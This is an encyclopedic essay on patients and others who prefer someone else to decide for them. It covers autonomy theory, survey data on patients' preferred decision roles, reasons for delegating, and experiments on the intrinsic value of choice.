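# People Who Prefer Others to Decide for Them, and Whether Self-Determination Can Be Waived

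## What it means to let someone else decide

A decision right is a person's moral or legal authority to settle a question about their own life, such as what work to do or whether to have an operation. Many people sometimes prefer not to use this right and ask a doctor, a relative or, more recently, an AI system to decide for them. Philosophers, doctors and courts disagree about what such a request achieves and whether others should go along with it. The disagreement is largely about autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the usual definition of autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, free of manipulation and distorting outside forces.

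The clearest cases come from medicine, because a doctor normally has to ask a patient before doing anything substantial to her. Suppose a woman has early breast cancer. Her surgeon can remove the whole breast, or remove only the tumour, followed by several weeks of radiotherapy. He explains that her chances of survival are about the same either way. She fully understands him, thinks for a minute and says, "You decide." That evening, before he has answered, she types the same facts into an AI system and asks it to decide too.

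The surgeon cannot simply operate, because the rule of informed consent requires him to tell a competent patient the material facts and get her agreement first. A competent patient, or one with capacity, is someone able to understand, weigh and communicate a decision. This woman is competent even though she would rather not choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the doctrine became dominant during the twentieth century, replacing an ethos of trust in the physician's judgement. An ancient Greek author whose work is attributed to Hippocrates had told doctors to "conceal most things from the patient". The patient now has mainly a veto. She can refuse either operation whatever the experts advise, but she cannot demand an organ reserved for someone ahead of her on the waiting list. Because the surgeon needs her permission, he cannot operate if she stays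 silent.

### Five things she might be doing

The surgeon could reasonably take "You decide" in several ways. The patient may only want advice, in which case she weighs his opinion with everything else she knows and makes up her own mind.

Following a recommendation goes further. If he says that he would keep the breast, and she agrees because he said so, she has deferred to him. To defer is to do what another person says because they say it, without settling the question on one's own judgement. Deference is hard to tell from outside, since the deferring patient signs the same form as a patient who has read the clinical trials. She still knows which operation she is agreeing to.

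A patient who delegates authorises someone else to decide before she knows what they will choose, and she usually keeps the power to take the decision back. If the surgeon then decides to remove the breast and she finds that she cannot bear the idea, she can still stop him. Her request to the AI system is different because the system cannot operate on her. She has to take its answer back to the hospital and give it as her own, and the surgeon will hear it as her choice. Although she spoke to the system as if delegating, she ends up deferring to it. This would change if she gave an AI agent the power to approve treatment in her name.

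Declining information is different from declining to choose. One patient may ask for every figure and then leave the choice to her doctor, while another refuses to hear any figures and picks the option with the fewest hospital visits. Informed consent requires a surgeon to inform the patient and to ask for her consent, and she might release him from one duty but not the other. This release is a waiver, a voluntary act by which a person frees others from a duty they owe her on a given occasion while keeping the right itself. The surgeon therefore owes her an explanation again before the next operation.

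To give up the right to decide, the woman in the clinic would have to make the surgeon's word on her treatment final from now on, so that her later objections counted for nothing. Philosophers call this alienation, which means giving up a right so that one cannot reclaim it at will, and they dispute whether anyone can give up a right over their own body in this way. She has not asked for this, and some of the unease about patients who say "you decide" would be fair only if they were asking for it.

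### Why choosing might matter

If someone keeps her right to choose but declines to use it, what she loses depends on why choosing is good. Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, gives the example of ordering from a restaurant menu. Ordering for himself is usually good for him because he is then likely to get something he enjoys. He calls this the predictive or instrumental value of choice, and says it depends on how well he knows the cuisine, whether he is drunk, and how good the other ways of deciding are. At an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may eat better if one of them orders for him.

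The same limits apply in the clinic. Defenders of informed consent, following John Stuart Mill, say that patients are usually the best judges of their own good, and that medical training hardly prepares a doctor to know what a patient cares about outside medicine. Both points are strong in the case of the breast operation, where the medical outcomes are close and the options differ in how she would live with each, but they are still generalisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent points out that patients' biases and ignorance about medicine arguably exceed those of physicians, and that deciding can itself be bad for a patient when it involves tortuous deliberation, exposes her to pressure from others or leaves her answerable for a mistake. It concludes that no standard theory of well-being implies that choosing autonomously always makes a patient's life better. A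 patient who believes that her surgeon understands both the disease and her priorities has an instrumental reason to let him choose.

Choosing can also matter for reasons other than the result. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would choose a better one, because a gift he has picked shows his feelings for her and the attention he has paid. He calls this demonstrative value, and says he feels it even more strongly about his career and how to live. The same value can also be a reason not to choose. If a friend and a stranger are competing for a job, he might prefer that the outcome not depend on him, so that nobody can read it as his verdict on their merits. Patients presumably vary in the same way. One woman will see the operation as a statement about her body and her life. Another will see it as a technical matter, like the choice between two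 similar antibiotics, and a third may dread having to see the result as her own doing.

Scanlon's remaining category is symbolic value. When people normally make a certain kind of choice for themselves unless they are incompetent, someone who lacks that choice looks incompetent. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, builds an account of medical ethics on this idea. A doctor who denies a patient a choice that he would give to others conveys that he thinks her less capable or less important than they are. On Walker's account, the opportunity to choose protects her standing, so a patient who turns down a real offer has not been insulted. Walker describes a man who discusses his treatment options with his adult daughter and then tells her to choose for him. She chooses no active intervention. If the point of choice is symbolic, nothing is wrong here. But if patients make their lives their own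 by the act of choosing, an offer is not enough and doctors should insist that they choose. The natural reply is that the father's decision to delegate was itself autonomous, but Walker notes that it may not have been if he never properly understood the risks.

Walker distinguishes between having an opportunity and using it, but Scanlon's own example makes that distinction a little less clear. In the restaurant, Scanlon already has the menu in his hands, and he still may prefer to order for himself because letting his friends do it would be a public admission that he knows little about food and wine. The symbolic loss comes from handing over the choice. Whether a patient suffers a similar loss depends on how others see her request. Few people think less of a woman for knowing less about surgery than a surgeon does, but a teenager or an old man with a failing memory might have good reason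 to be seen choosing, because others already doubt their competence.

All of these are ways in which choosing can be good or bad for the chooser. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, argues that autonomy is also a claim that people have authority to make on one another. His example is a middle-aged daughter who visits her parents, who want her to eat her broccoli. Suppose they have considered everything, including how much running her own life matters to her well-being, and concluded that she would be better off if they pestered her into eating it. Darwall thinks they have gone wrong even if their conclusion is correct, because the decision is hers and treating it as a question about her welfare fails to respect her as an equal.

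Whether autonomy is a benefit or a claim matters a good deal for people who do not want to decide. If it is a benefit, like a good diet, a doctor could try to supply it by making a reluctant patient choose. If it is a claim, it is the patient's to press, and it seems that she may also choose not to. A surgeon who forced the decision on her for her own good would then be acting rather like the parents.

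### Sovereignty and non-alienation

Autonomy can mean either a life that suits the person or a say that others must respect. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, calls the first non-alienation, which is living in line with one's own deep commitments, and the second sovereignty, which is having the final say over a matter. Suppose his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt even after he insists. She violates his sovereignty, since the salt on his dinner is his business, but no deep commitment of his is at stake. *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (Enoch 2023) gives the example of a man committed to his diet who gives in to a fancy dessert. Nobody forced him, so he was sovereign, but he acted against what he most cares about. If his son snatches the plate away, the man's life fits his commitments better, but he no longer has the final say.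 Enoch credits an earlier version of the distinction to the bioethicists Daniel Brudney and John Lantos.

The patient's "you decide" can satisfy one of these values but not the other. Suppose she looks after a disabled brother and has arranged her life around never leaving him alone for long. The surgeon, who does not know this, chooses the smaller operation, which requires weeks of daily travel for radiotherapy. She had the final say, because she appointed him and could have overruled him, but the outcome conflicts with one of her deepest commitments. Now suppose the surgeon knows about the brother and plans to remove the breast. On the morning of the operation she tells him to stop, but he goes ahead because he is sure that it suits her life. Even if he is right about her commitments, he has gravely violated her sovereignty.

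So a good guess about what she would have chosen cannot replace her request. Enoch argues that hypothetical consent, the consent a person would have given under other conditions, can sometimes satisfy the concern for non-alienation. This is why doctors may give blood to an unconscious stranger, and why they should hesitate if she is a Christian Scientist who would have refused it. Where sovereignty is concerned, he says, hypothetical consent "really is no consent at all". The surgeon who chooses for a conscious woman needs her actual authorisation, however well he knows her.

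Leaving certain decisions to others may itself be one of a person's deep commitments, for instance because of her faith or the way her family has always lived. A doctor who made her choose alone would leave the final say with her but make her act against her own values.

Enoch does not think that having both values side by side is quite enough. His later article compares autonomy to archery, where the full achievement is hitting the target through skill, and even a skilled archer falls short if the hit is a fluke. Likewise, a fully autonomous choice fits the person's commitments because it was hers to make. If this is right, it matters how a patient hands over her decision. If she picks a surgeon because he has known her for years, her own say helps explain why the result suits her. She has mostly been lucky if she says "you decide" to whoever is on duty and it turns out well. Enoch's own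 examples are nudges, small changes in how options are presented that steer people's choices, and applying his view to delegation is less certain. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so a shortfall in one decision need not matter much over a whole life. The philosopher Mikhail Valdman holds that something close to sovereignty has no value at all, in which case only the fit with the patient's commitments would count.

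### Raz's exception

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz (2006) asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer is the service conception of authority, and Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its three main conditions. First, a person must follow the reasons she already has better if she intends to be guided by the authority than if she does not. Second, the authority must base its directives on those same reasons. Third, the matter must be one where following the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Raz was thinking chiefly of rulers and laws, but the conditions apply fairly easily to a surgeon who can weigh a patient's circumstances better than the patient can. He did not think that accepting such guidance means giving up one's reason, because the person uses her own judgement to choose whom to follow. Under the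 third condition, however, even a wiser authority has no claim to be followed in matters where deciding for oneself counts for more than deciding correctly.

Raz's reasons for that exception suggest that it might hold even for someone who does not want to decide. As Kirby explains, Raz thought that people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their projects and relationships, and he counted autonomy as "an aspect of the good life". He also held that whether someone has a reason is a matter of fact, so she can have one without believing that she does. On this view, the patient could have a reason to choose her own operation even if she wished she had none, much as people can have reasons to exercise that they wish they didn't have. For Scanlon, by contrast, the non-instrumental value of a choice lies in the significance that choosing has for the person. If this choice means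 little to the patient, or she would hate to have made it, most of that value is gone.

The breast operation is a hard case for both views because it falls somewhere between a technical question and a choice of career or husband. It affects how the patient will live and how she will feel in her own body. Even if Raz's exception covers it, this shows only that she has a reason to decide. A surgeon who refused to choose for her would need a further argument about what he may do to get her to act on that reason.

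## How many patients want doctors to decide

In American surveys alone, the share of people who want doctors to decide ranges from 6% to 71%. Researchers have worded their questions differently and surveyed very different groups of people, so the percentages mean little unless the reader knows what was asked.

### The Control Preferences Scale

Most researchers who study these preferences use the Control Preferences Scale, which grew out of work on how people with life-threatening illnesses make treatment decisions. *The Control Preferences Scale* (Degner, Sloan and Venkatesh, 1997) says it measures "the degree of control an individual wants to assume" over decisions about medical treatment. The patient looks at five cards, each showing a possible role in a cartoon and a sentence. On the first card, she chooses her treatment herself. On the second, she makes the final choice after seriously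 considering her doctor's opinion. On the third, she and the doctor share responsibility for deciding. On the fourth, the doctor makes the final decision but seriously considers her opinion, and on the fifth, she leaves all treatment decisions to the doctor.

In the original procedure, the patient compares the cards two at a time until she has ranked all five. Later researchers have often simplified this. *Predicting the preferences for involvement in medical decision making* had psychiatric inpatients sort the cards but analysed only each patient's first choice. Researchers then usually merge the five answers into three groups: active (the first two cards), collaborative (the third) and passive (the fourth and fifth). Some group the answers differently. *Do socio-economically disadvantaged patients prefer shared decision-making?* also counts patients who want to share the decision as active.

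In *Preferred Roles in Treatment Decision Making Among Patients With Cancer*, Singh and colleagues (2010) pooled the records of 3,491 cancer patients from six American and Canadian studies. Of these patients, 3,276 had picked the role they wanted in treatment decisions, and 2,742 had also picked the role they felt they had played.

| Role | Usual group | Wanted it | Had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient decides | Active | 4.7% | 4.1% |
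| Patient decides after considering the doctor's opinion | Active | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| Patient and doctor share the decision | Collaborative | 49.1% | 34.3% |
| Doctor decides after considering the patient's opinion | Passive | 15.3% | 13.9% |
| Doctor decides | Passive | 9.4% | 21.7% |

A quarter of these patients count as passive, but fewer than one in ten wanted to leave everything to the doctor. The rest of the passive group wanted the doctor to listen to them before deciding. In the right-hand column, the number of patients whose doctor did this is about the same as the number who wanted it, but the number whose doctor simply decided is more than twice the number who wanted that.

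The cards describe who decides, but not how the patient makes up her mind. A woman who intends to agree to whatever her surgeon recommends, because he recommends it, could honestly pick the second card, since she will have considered his opinion and made the final choice. She would then count as active even though she is deferring to him. The third card describes shared responsibility for the decision, but doesn't specify whose view prevails if the patient and doctor disagree.

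### Joining the discussion and making the decision

That gap probably explains much of the disagreement between surveys. The 6% figure comes from *Association of Actual and Preferred Decision Roles With Patient-Reported Quality of Care* (Kehl, Landrum and colleagues, 2015), which asked 5,315 Americans recently diagnosed with lung or colorectal cancer which of the five roles they preferred. The patients came from five regions of the country, several health maintenance organisations and veterans' hospitals. Of the 5,315, 58% wanted to share decisions with their doctors, 36% wanted to make decisions themselves, and 6%, or 314 people, wanted the doctors in control. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* (Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same pattern among 7,169 men, of whom 62.2% preferred a collaborative role, 32.4%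 an active one and 5.5% a passive one.

In a national survey that ran alongside the 2002 General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults, 2,765 respondents answered separate questions about looking for information, discussing the options and making the final decision. Nearly all (96%) wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask for their opinions, yet 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. At least 48% of the sample therefore held both preferences.

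The fourth card exactly fits someone who wants a proper discussion and then wants the doctor to decide, but the third also fits if she thinks of a good discussion as deciding together. If many such people pick the third card, a survey will show a large majority for sharing and a small minority for doctors deciding, even though half of the same people would leave the final decision to the doctor. The 6% and the 52% could therefore both be accurate, but this is an inference, because neither survey put both kinds of question to the same respondents.

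The figure is higher still when patients are not offered a middle option. *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction* (Ruhnke, Tak and Meltzer, 2020) analysed answers from 13,902 people admitted to the general medicine wards of a Chicago hospital between 2004 and 2012. Of these, 71.1% agreed with the statement "I prefer to leave decisions about my medical care up to my doctor", though almost half of those agreed only "somewhat". Patients who would have chosen to share decisions had to lean one way or the other. The patients themselves also differed from those in the 2002 survey. About half rated their own health as fair or poor, and more than half had no education beyond high school. In the 2002 survey, both traits were associated with a preference for leaving decisions to doctors.

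Wanting information is also separate from wanting to decide. In the 2002 survey, 44% preferred to rely on their doctors for medical knowledge over looking for it themselves. That is a preference about who does the research, and these patients may still expect a full explanation from their doctors. Some questionnaires, such as the Autonomy Preference Index, score the wish to decide and the wish for information separately. *Which questionnaires can be used to elicit patients' preferences regarding patient-provider consultations?* lists several versions of this index. Reviewing earlier research, Ruhnke and colleagues concluded that patients generally want information but often wish to delegate decisions.

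"You decide" is poor evidence that the surgeon's patient would rather not hear about survival rates and side effects, since most people who leave decisions to doctors still want an explanation.

### Age, schooling, illness and country

In *Patients' preference for involvement in medical decision making*, Say, Murtagh and Thomson (2006) reviewed the research and found that younger people, better-educated people and women fairly consistently preferred a more active role. In the 2002 survey, however, the preference for an active role rose with age until about 45 and then fell. African American and Hispanic respondents were more likely than others to want doctors to make the decisions.

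In the pooled cancer data, patients' preferences varied most with schooling. Among patients who had only been to grade school, 49% wanted a passive role, compared with 32% of those who had finished high school and 22% of those with more education. But 64% of the grade-school group ended up in a passive role, so doctors decided for many who had not wanted it. Brom, Hopmans and colleagues (2014), in *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, worry that doctors who simply go along with such preferences may widen gaps in care, because older and less-educated patients are often the most vulnerable. That worry is strongest if these patients hand over decisions because nobody has ever helped them to take part, but the surveys provide little evidence about motives.

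The pattern is less clear for sex. Before adjustment, the men and women in Singh's data wanted a passive role about equally often (30% and 29%), but 40% of the women had one, compared with 24% of the men. After Singh and colleagues adjusted for age, country and cancer stage, women wanted a more active role than men did. But in *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan*, women preferred a passive role more often than men. Of the 200 patients in that study, 40.5% wanted a passive role, far more than in the large American and German cancer surveys.

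Canadians also wanted a passive role more often than Americans (33% versus 14%), and the difference remained after adjustment for education. Singh and colleagues suggest that Americans may be more used to making decisions about their care because they have to choose insurers and pay part of their bills. The timing of the surveys could also explain the difference. Of the 900 Americans, 797 came from a study of cancer survivors, who were looking back on their treatment, while the Canadians answered around the time of diagnosis or before treatment, when they still had a decision to make.

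Timing and wording seem to matter elsewhere too. Brom and colleagues reviewed 44 papers covering 52 groups of patients. A passive role was the most common preference in 12 of the 29 groups asked about medical decisions in general, but in only 2 of the 22 asked about a specific treatment. People may be more willing to give up medical decisions in the abstract than a decision about their own breast or bowel. Passive answers were also more common after a decision than before it, perhaps because patients whose doctors had decided came to believe they had wanted that. These comparisons are between studies that differ in many other ways, and they do not predict the results of individual studies well. Kehl and colleagues asked cancer patients a general question some months after diagnosis, which should have produced many passive answers, but only 6% of patients gave one.

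A patient's wishes can also vary with the decision. Smith, Pandit and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Patient Activation in Preferences for Shared Decision Making*, gave 3,400 American adults a list of six common decisions and asked which ones patients benefit from sharing with their doctors. For changes in diet and exercise, 71.8% saw a benefit, compared with 60.1% for choosing between treatments such as drugs and surgery, and 53.1% for deciding whether a diagnostic test was necessary. Unlike in most research, older respondents generally favored sharing more than the youngest did. However, respondents were asked what is good for patients, so some may have endorsed sharing in principle without wanting to do it themselves.

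Singh and colleagues found that preferences about who should decide varied too much among people of the same age, sex and nationality for these traits to predict what one person wants. The surgeon therefore couldn't use them to guess his own patient's preference.

### Whether preferences are changing

There is some evidence that patients have become keener to take part in decisions. Chewning, Bylund and colleagues (2012), in *Patient preferences for shared decisions*, reviewed 115 studies from 1980 to 2007. Most patients preferred to share decisions with their doctors in half of the studies published before 2000 and in 71% of those published from 2000 on. These are percentages of studies, not of patients. Chewning and colleagues also found that the choice of questionnaire affected the answers, so part of the rise may reflect changes in how researchers asked. The rise also does not necessarily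 mean that fewer people want the doctor to have the last word.

The newest figures look much like those from 2002. Engelberts and colleagues (2025) found that almost all patients wanted to be involved in decisions, while about half preferred their doctors to make the decisions. The researchers recommend that doctors talk with patients about how a decision will be made before making it.

Recent results on the Control Preferences Scale vary as widely as older ones. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, only 6 of 71 kidney transplant patients (8%) preferred a passive role at the start, and the share had barely changed by their latest follow-up visit. These patients had lived with a serious illness and had volunteered for a trial. By contrast, 60.2% of the 304 patients with high blood pressure in *The role of medication timing and patient involvement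 in adherence to treatment* preferred a passive role, and only 12.8% an active one. A 2026 summary of a large survey, epocrates' *Patient preferences vary widely with clues by age and sex*, supports much the same advice as Singh's older data, that age and sex may help doctors decide where to start the conversation but doctors still need to have it.

The blood-pressure patients also show how much a "passive" answer can leave out. When researchers asked what would encourage them to take part in decisions, 80.9% mentioned being able to fit their pills around daily routines, such as taking them before breakfast or after coffee. They must have included many of the people who wanted the doctor to choose the treatment. Leaving the choice of drug to the doctor and the timing to the patient is sensible if, as Scanlon argued, choosing is useful mainly where the chooser knows best, since the doctor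 knows more about the drugs and the patient knows more about her own routine.

### When patients get a role they did not want

About 60% of patients get the kind of role they preferred, both on average across the groups Brom and colleagues reviewed and in Singh's pooled data. Only 6% of Singh's patients had an extreme mismatch, wanting an active role and getting a passive one or the reverse. Among all of Singh's mismatched patients, 57% had less of a say than they wanted and 43% had more. Brom and colleagues found a stronger imbalance in the same direction. In 36 of their groups, most mismatched patients had wanted more involvement, and in 9, most had wanted less.

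Patients who were given more say than they wanted are easy to overlook. Since 2018 the GP Patient Survey, which covers general practice in England, has included a question on whether patients were involved in decisions as much as they wanted to be. According to the Nuffield Trust's *Patient experience*, 61% answered "definitely" between 2018 and 2021, and 56% did in 2022 and 2023. A patient whose doctor made her choose when she didn't want to could truthfully answer yes, because she was involved at least as much as she wanted.

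Singh and colleagues argue that pressing reluctant patients to take part in decisions is "just as harmful" as shutting out those who want a say. Their data cannot support this, because the study compared roles and did not measure harm. Brom and colleagues cite other studies that give some support, linking pressure to take an active part with regret, anxiety and less confidence in the decision. If Singh and colleagues are right, patients who want their doctor to decide should be happiest when the doctor does.

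Kehl and colleagues asked cancer patients who had actually made each decision about surgery, chemotherapy or radiotherapy, and how they rated the quality of the care that came with it. After adjustment for health, income, education and other differences, patients rated their care as excellent for 69.5% of shared decisions and 59.7% of those that doctors controlled. The gap was wider among patients who had said they preferred doctors to be in control, at 74.8% for shared decisions and 56.8% for doctor-controlled ones. Kehl and colleagues concluded that doctors should try to share decisions with all cancer patients, including those who would rather not lead. In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *physician controlled decisions in cancer care linked to lower quality rating*, Sarah Hawley and Reshma Jagsi pointed out that earlier research had traced satisfaction to whether patients got the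 role they wanted.

The comparison among patients who wanted doctors in control includes only 237 doctor-controlled decisions and 143 shared ones. The odds of an excellent rating were 64% lower when the doctor had decided, with a margin of error from 37% to 80%. Even a 37% reduction is sizeable, so chance is not the main problem with the comparison.

The cause of the difference is harder to establish. The same patients described how the decision was made and gave the rating, up to six months after diagnosis. Those who felt badly treated may have been more likely to remember being left out. Or a hurried doctor may have decided without much discussion and also given worse care in other ways, which sharing the decision would not have fixed. Kehl and colleagues acknowledge that differences they did not measure may explain part of the result. They also asked patients about their general preferences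 but about their actual role in each treatment decision, and a patient who usually leaves decisions to doctors may have wanted a say in a particular operation.

Merging the five roles into three can also hide mismatches. A patient who wanted her doctors to decide after considering her opinion counts as having got what she wanted even if they decided with little or no input from her, because both roles fall under doctor control. Brom and colleagues warn that this kind of merging can make matches look more common than they are. Singh's figures suggest that the problem could be large, because many more patients had doctors who simply decided than had wanted this. Some of the low ratings in Kehl's study may therefore have come from patients who had delegated the decision but still wanted their opinions considered.

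Even at face value, the result favours discussion more than making patients choose. Patients who preferred doctor control but made the decision themselves rated their care as excellent for 65.0% of 111 decisions. That is below the figure for shared decisions, although with so few decisions the difference could be due to chance. A surgeon could follow Kehl's advice by asking his patient what matters to her and telling her what he is thinking, and still make the recommendation she asked for.

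Ruhnke and colleagues found that patients who preferred to leave decisions to doctors were more satisfied with their care. Among those who definitely agreed with leaving decisions to the doctor, 7.3% were dissatisfied with their care overall, compared with 14.2% of those who definitely disagreed. Patients stated their preference soon after admission and rated the hospital 30 days after leaving it, so the care they rated is unlikely to have produced the preference. Ruhnke and colleagues think that people who want to take part may expect more of their doctors and so be more easily disappointed. They also acknowledge that past bad experiences may have made some patients more eager to decide and harder to satisfy.

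This does not contradict Kehl's main finding, because Ruhnke and colleagues recorded what patients preferred, not who decided. The two studies do disagree about what this preference is associated with. In Kehl's study, patients who preferred doctor control rated their care about as highly as others did but were less likely to give their doctors the top rating for communication. However, these patients were the 6% who turned down an explicit offer to share decisions, and many of the 71% in Chicago might well have accepted one. Neither group of researchers recorded whether patients had told their doctors what role they wanted, so the data can't distinguish doctors who decided because the patient asked them to from doctors who never thought to ask the patient.

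## Why people hand decisions over

The surveys show how many patients want a doctor to decide, but they provide little evidence about why. In *The Life of the Sick Person*, Schneider (1998), a law professor, looks for reasons mainly in the memoirs of people who had been seriously ill. He thinks medical ethicists have assumed too readily that everyone wants to control the decisions that matter most to them. The patients he quotes were exhausted, frightened or occupied with something else, and few objected to making choices in general. His evidence shows that these motives exist but not how common they are, because people who publish memoirs are unusual and he picked the passages to support his case.

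### Expertise, exhaustion and blame

The simplest reason to let someone else decide is that they know more. In an earlier review, *Bioethics with a Human Face* (1994), Schneider describes research by Charles Lidz and colleagues, who found that most of the patients they studied thought treatment decisions belonged mainly or wholly to doctors. The patients cited doctors' technical expertise and their commitment to patients' interests. Both are needed, because an expert who did not care about the patient would be a poor person to make her decisions.

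Doctors often hand over decisions when they fall ill, and lack of knowledge can't explain why. Franz Ingelfinger, an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, developed the disease he had specialised in. Physician friends sent him conflicting advice, which left him and his family more and more distraught, although his son and daughter-in-law were also doctors. Then a friend told him, "What you need is a doctor." He found one who would take charge and felt immediate relief. Expertise may still have played some part, since a doctor who is not afraid for his own life can probably judge more clearly.

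Illness also uses up the attention that a decision requires. One cancer patient could not read a newspaper for more than fifteen minutes. The choreographer Agnes de Mille found every ordinary act so hard after her stroke that she left the medical details to her doctors and saved her energy for surviving. In a study included in Schneider's review, Jack Ende and colleagues asked 312 clinic patients to imagine increasingly severe illnesses. The patients wanted to decide less as the imagined illness got worse.

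Healthy people may not foresee that they will want to delegate decisions when they are ill. Lesley Degner and Jeffrey Sloan found that 64% of a sample of Winnipeg residents expected to want an active role in treatment decisions if they got cancer, but only 12% of newly diagnosed cancer patients wanted one. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so illness may not explain the whole gap. Still, a patient who delegates because she is exhausted may want to make the next decision herself once she has recovered.

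Others would rather give their attention to other things. The writer Wilfrid Sheed, who had polio, depression and cancer, found medicine boring. He wanted doctors to tell him what to do and then talk about the World Series. Some patients spend what energy they have on work and household bills, or on religious questions that their illness has made urgent. Some people also enjoy being looked after. One doctor who became a patient secretly cherished the days in hospital when there was nothing to decide. Even at a birth clinic for women who wanted to escape medical authority, clients told the sociologist Ellen Annandale that they were relieved to leave decisions to the midwives. These women were presumably healthy and had chosen whom to trust.

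A decision can also be painful in itself. To choose well, a patient has to think about what might happen to her, and some patients give up the choice because they can't bear to. Others fear blame. Robert Murphy, an anthropologist with a spinal tumour, observed that if a patient's efforts can bring about his recovery, his failure to recover can look like his own fault. A patient who leaves the choice of treatment to her doctor can blame the doctor if it fails. People deciding whether to donate a kidney sometimes escape responsibility by describing the donation as inevitable and so "no decision at all".

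Schneider concludes that many of these patients want to avoid the burden of deciding, and do not necessarily think anyone else knows their interests better. Some pass the decision to their families instead of their doctors. A patient's reason for not wanting to decide affects what a doctor can usefully say. If the woman with breast cancer thinks she knows too little, her surgeon can explain that the choice depends mostly on how she wants to live, which she knows more about than he does. But the same explanation could make things worse if she is afraid of blaming herself later.

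### Parents of dying newborns

If people give up painful choices to avoid guilt, those who do not choose should feel less guilt. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) examined this among parents whose newborn babies had died after a decision to withdraw or limit life support. They analysed nine American and ten French interviews from a larger study. Doctors in the American units asked the parents to decide, while those in the French units made the decision themselves and presumed the parents' consent. The interviewers first contacted the parents two to three months after the death.

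The American parents generally described deeper and more persistent grief, and several blamed themselves. One mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents mentioned guilt. But parents in both countries had mixed feelings about who should decide. Most of the Americans seemed satisfied to have taken part, but wished they had not had to choose. Several French parents were glad that the doctors had spared them the decision, while others were upset that nobody had asked them, and one mother expressed both views. Both groups wanted to know what was happening to their babies. Orfali and Gordon's *Autonomy Gone Awry*, which reports on the larger study that also included parents whose babies survived, likewise found that the French parents were more satisfied with the care and coped better with losing a child.

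The two countries differed in more than who decided. American parents dealt with medical teams that changed more often, and French doctors gave less information and tended to present the outlook as more certain. French doctors also decided without being asked, so the parents had not delegated the decision. A parent who does ask a doctor to decide might still feel responsible for having asked.

Botti and colleagues ran experiments with students at Cornell University to rule out some of these differences. In one, 177 students imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. Some had to choose whether to withdraw treatment, and others read that the doctors had decided to withdraw it. Students who chose withdrawal rated their negative feelings at 7.35 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 6.61 for those whose doctors had described both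 options and then decided. The average was 7.53 when the doctors decided without mentioning the option of continuing treatment, so students who did not choose had less negative feelings than those who did only if the doctors had explained the alternatives.

The students who chose strongly disliked having to choose, rating it 1.6 out of 9. But when asked how much they would rather the doctors had decided, they averaged 2.7. Students in the explained version who had not chosen were more willing to switch roles, averaging 4.8. People can evidently dislike making a decision and still not want someone else to make it.

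In another experiment, some students read that the doctors saw no alternative to withdrawing treatment. Among these students, those who chose felt no worse than those who did not. Botti and colleagues think a firm recommendation makes the outcome feel less like the chooser's own doing. If so, a surgeon who recommends firmly could leave the final say with his patient and still spare her some of the guilt. However, nearly half of the change in the gap between choosers and non-choosers came from non-choosers feeling worse, which this explanation does not cover. The experiment also can't show how long guilt lasts, because the students only imagined a tragedy for fifteen minutes.

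A later French study, *Living with a Crucial Decision*, compared parents within one country, using interviews with 164 bereaved parents three years after their babies had died in four French units. Parents most appreciated sharing the decision. They felt positive about leaving it to doctors only if the doctors had communicated well. Those who felt that doctors had informed them and then left them to decide described anxiety and abandonment. In the long run, parents were helped by doctors who explicitly shared responsibility and said which option they preferred. These findings suggest that some of the American parents' distress came from having to decide alone.

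Parents' memories of their role are not entirely reliable, though. In the study *Context of a neonatal death affects parental perception of end-of-life care*, the medical team made the decision and asked parents how far they approved of it. Three months later, some parents said they had been the main decision-makers. A doctor who takes over a decision to protect a parent from guilt may therefore not succeed, because the parent may later remember the decision as her own.

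### Paying to keep control

Outside medicine, economists and psychologists have found that many people will give up money to avoid handing over a decision. It is hard to show that they value the decision itself and not just the better result they expect from making it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had participants either choose a project that affected their own and a partner's earnings or let the partner choose. Each participant stated the minimum effort the partner would have to promise before they would delegate. At that minimum, keeping the decision and giving it away should have been equally attractive. The researchers then offered the same two sets of possible earnings as lotteries, with no decision attached. Most participants preferred the lottery with the earnings from delegating, which means they had been accepting worse prospects to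 keep control.

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used a simpler task. Its 50 participants repeatedly chose between two shapes, trying to win £10 in some rounds and to avoid losing £10 in others. The outcomes were random, so each participant was right half the time. Participants could instead delegate the choice to a computer algorithm after seeing its success rate and fee. Delegating was the better bet in half the rounds, but participants delegated in only about 29%. They chose for themselves in nearly half of the rounds where delegating was better, but delegated in only about 5% of the rounds where choosing for themselves was better.

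When there was money to win, participants could expect £5 per round by choosing for themselves. On average, they became as likely to delegate as to choose only when the algorithm offered £8.15, so control was worth £3.15 to them. When there was money to lose, it was worth £4.18. Overconfidence explained some of this, since participants thought they were right 57% of the time, but after correcting for that belief, control was still worth £2.50 and £3.53. Keeping control actually cost them less, about 70p a round, because many of the offers were clearly good or bad. Participants also judged fairly accurately how well they were delegating, which suggests that they knew they were paying for control.

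Averages like these don't show that some people would rather not choose. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, recruited 1,422 people online and looked for two lotteries that each person found equally attractive, so that nobody had a financial reason to care who chose between them. They then varied the price of choosing, and another participant chose for anyone who declined. Of the participants, 53.8% were willing to pay to choose, 27.1% would give up a bonus to have the other person choose, and the remaining 19.1% would do neither. On average, those who wanted to choose would pay 14% of the lottery's expected value, and those who preferred not to would give up 9%.

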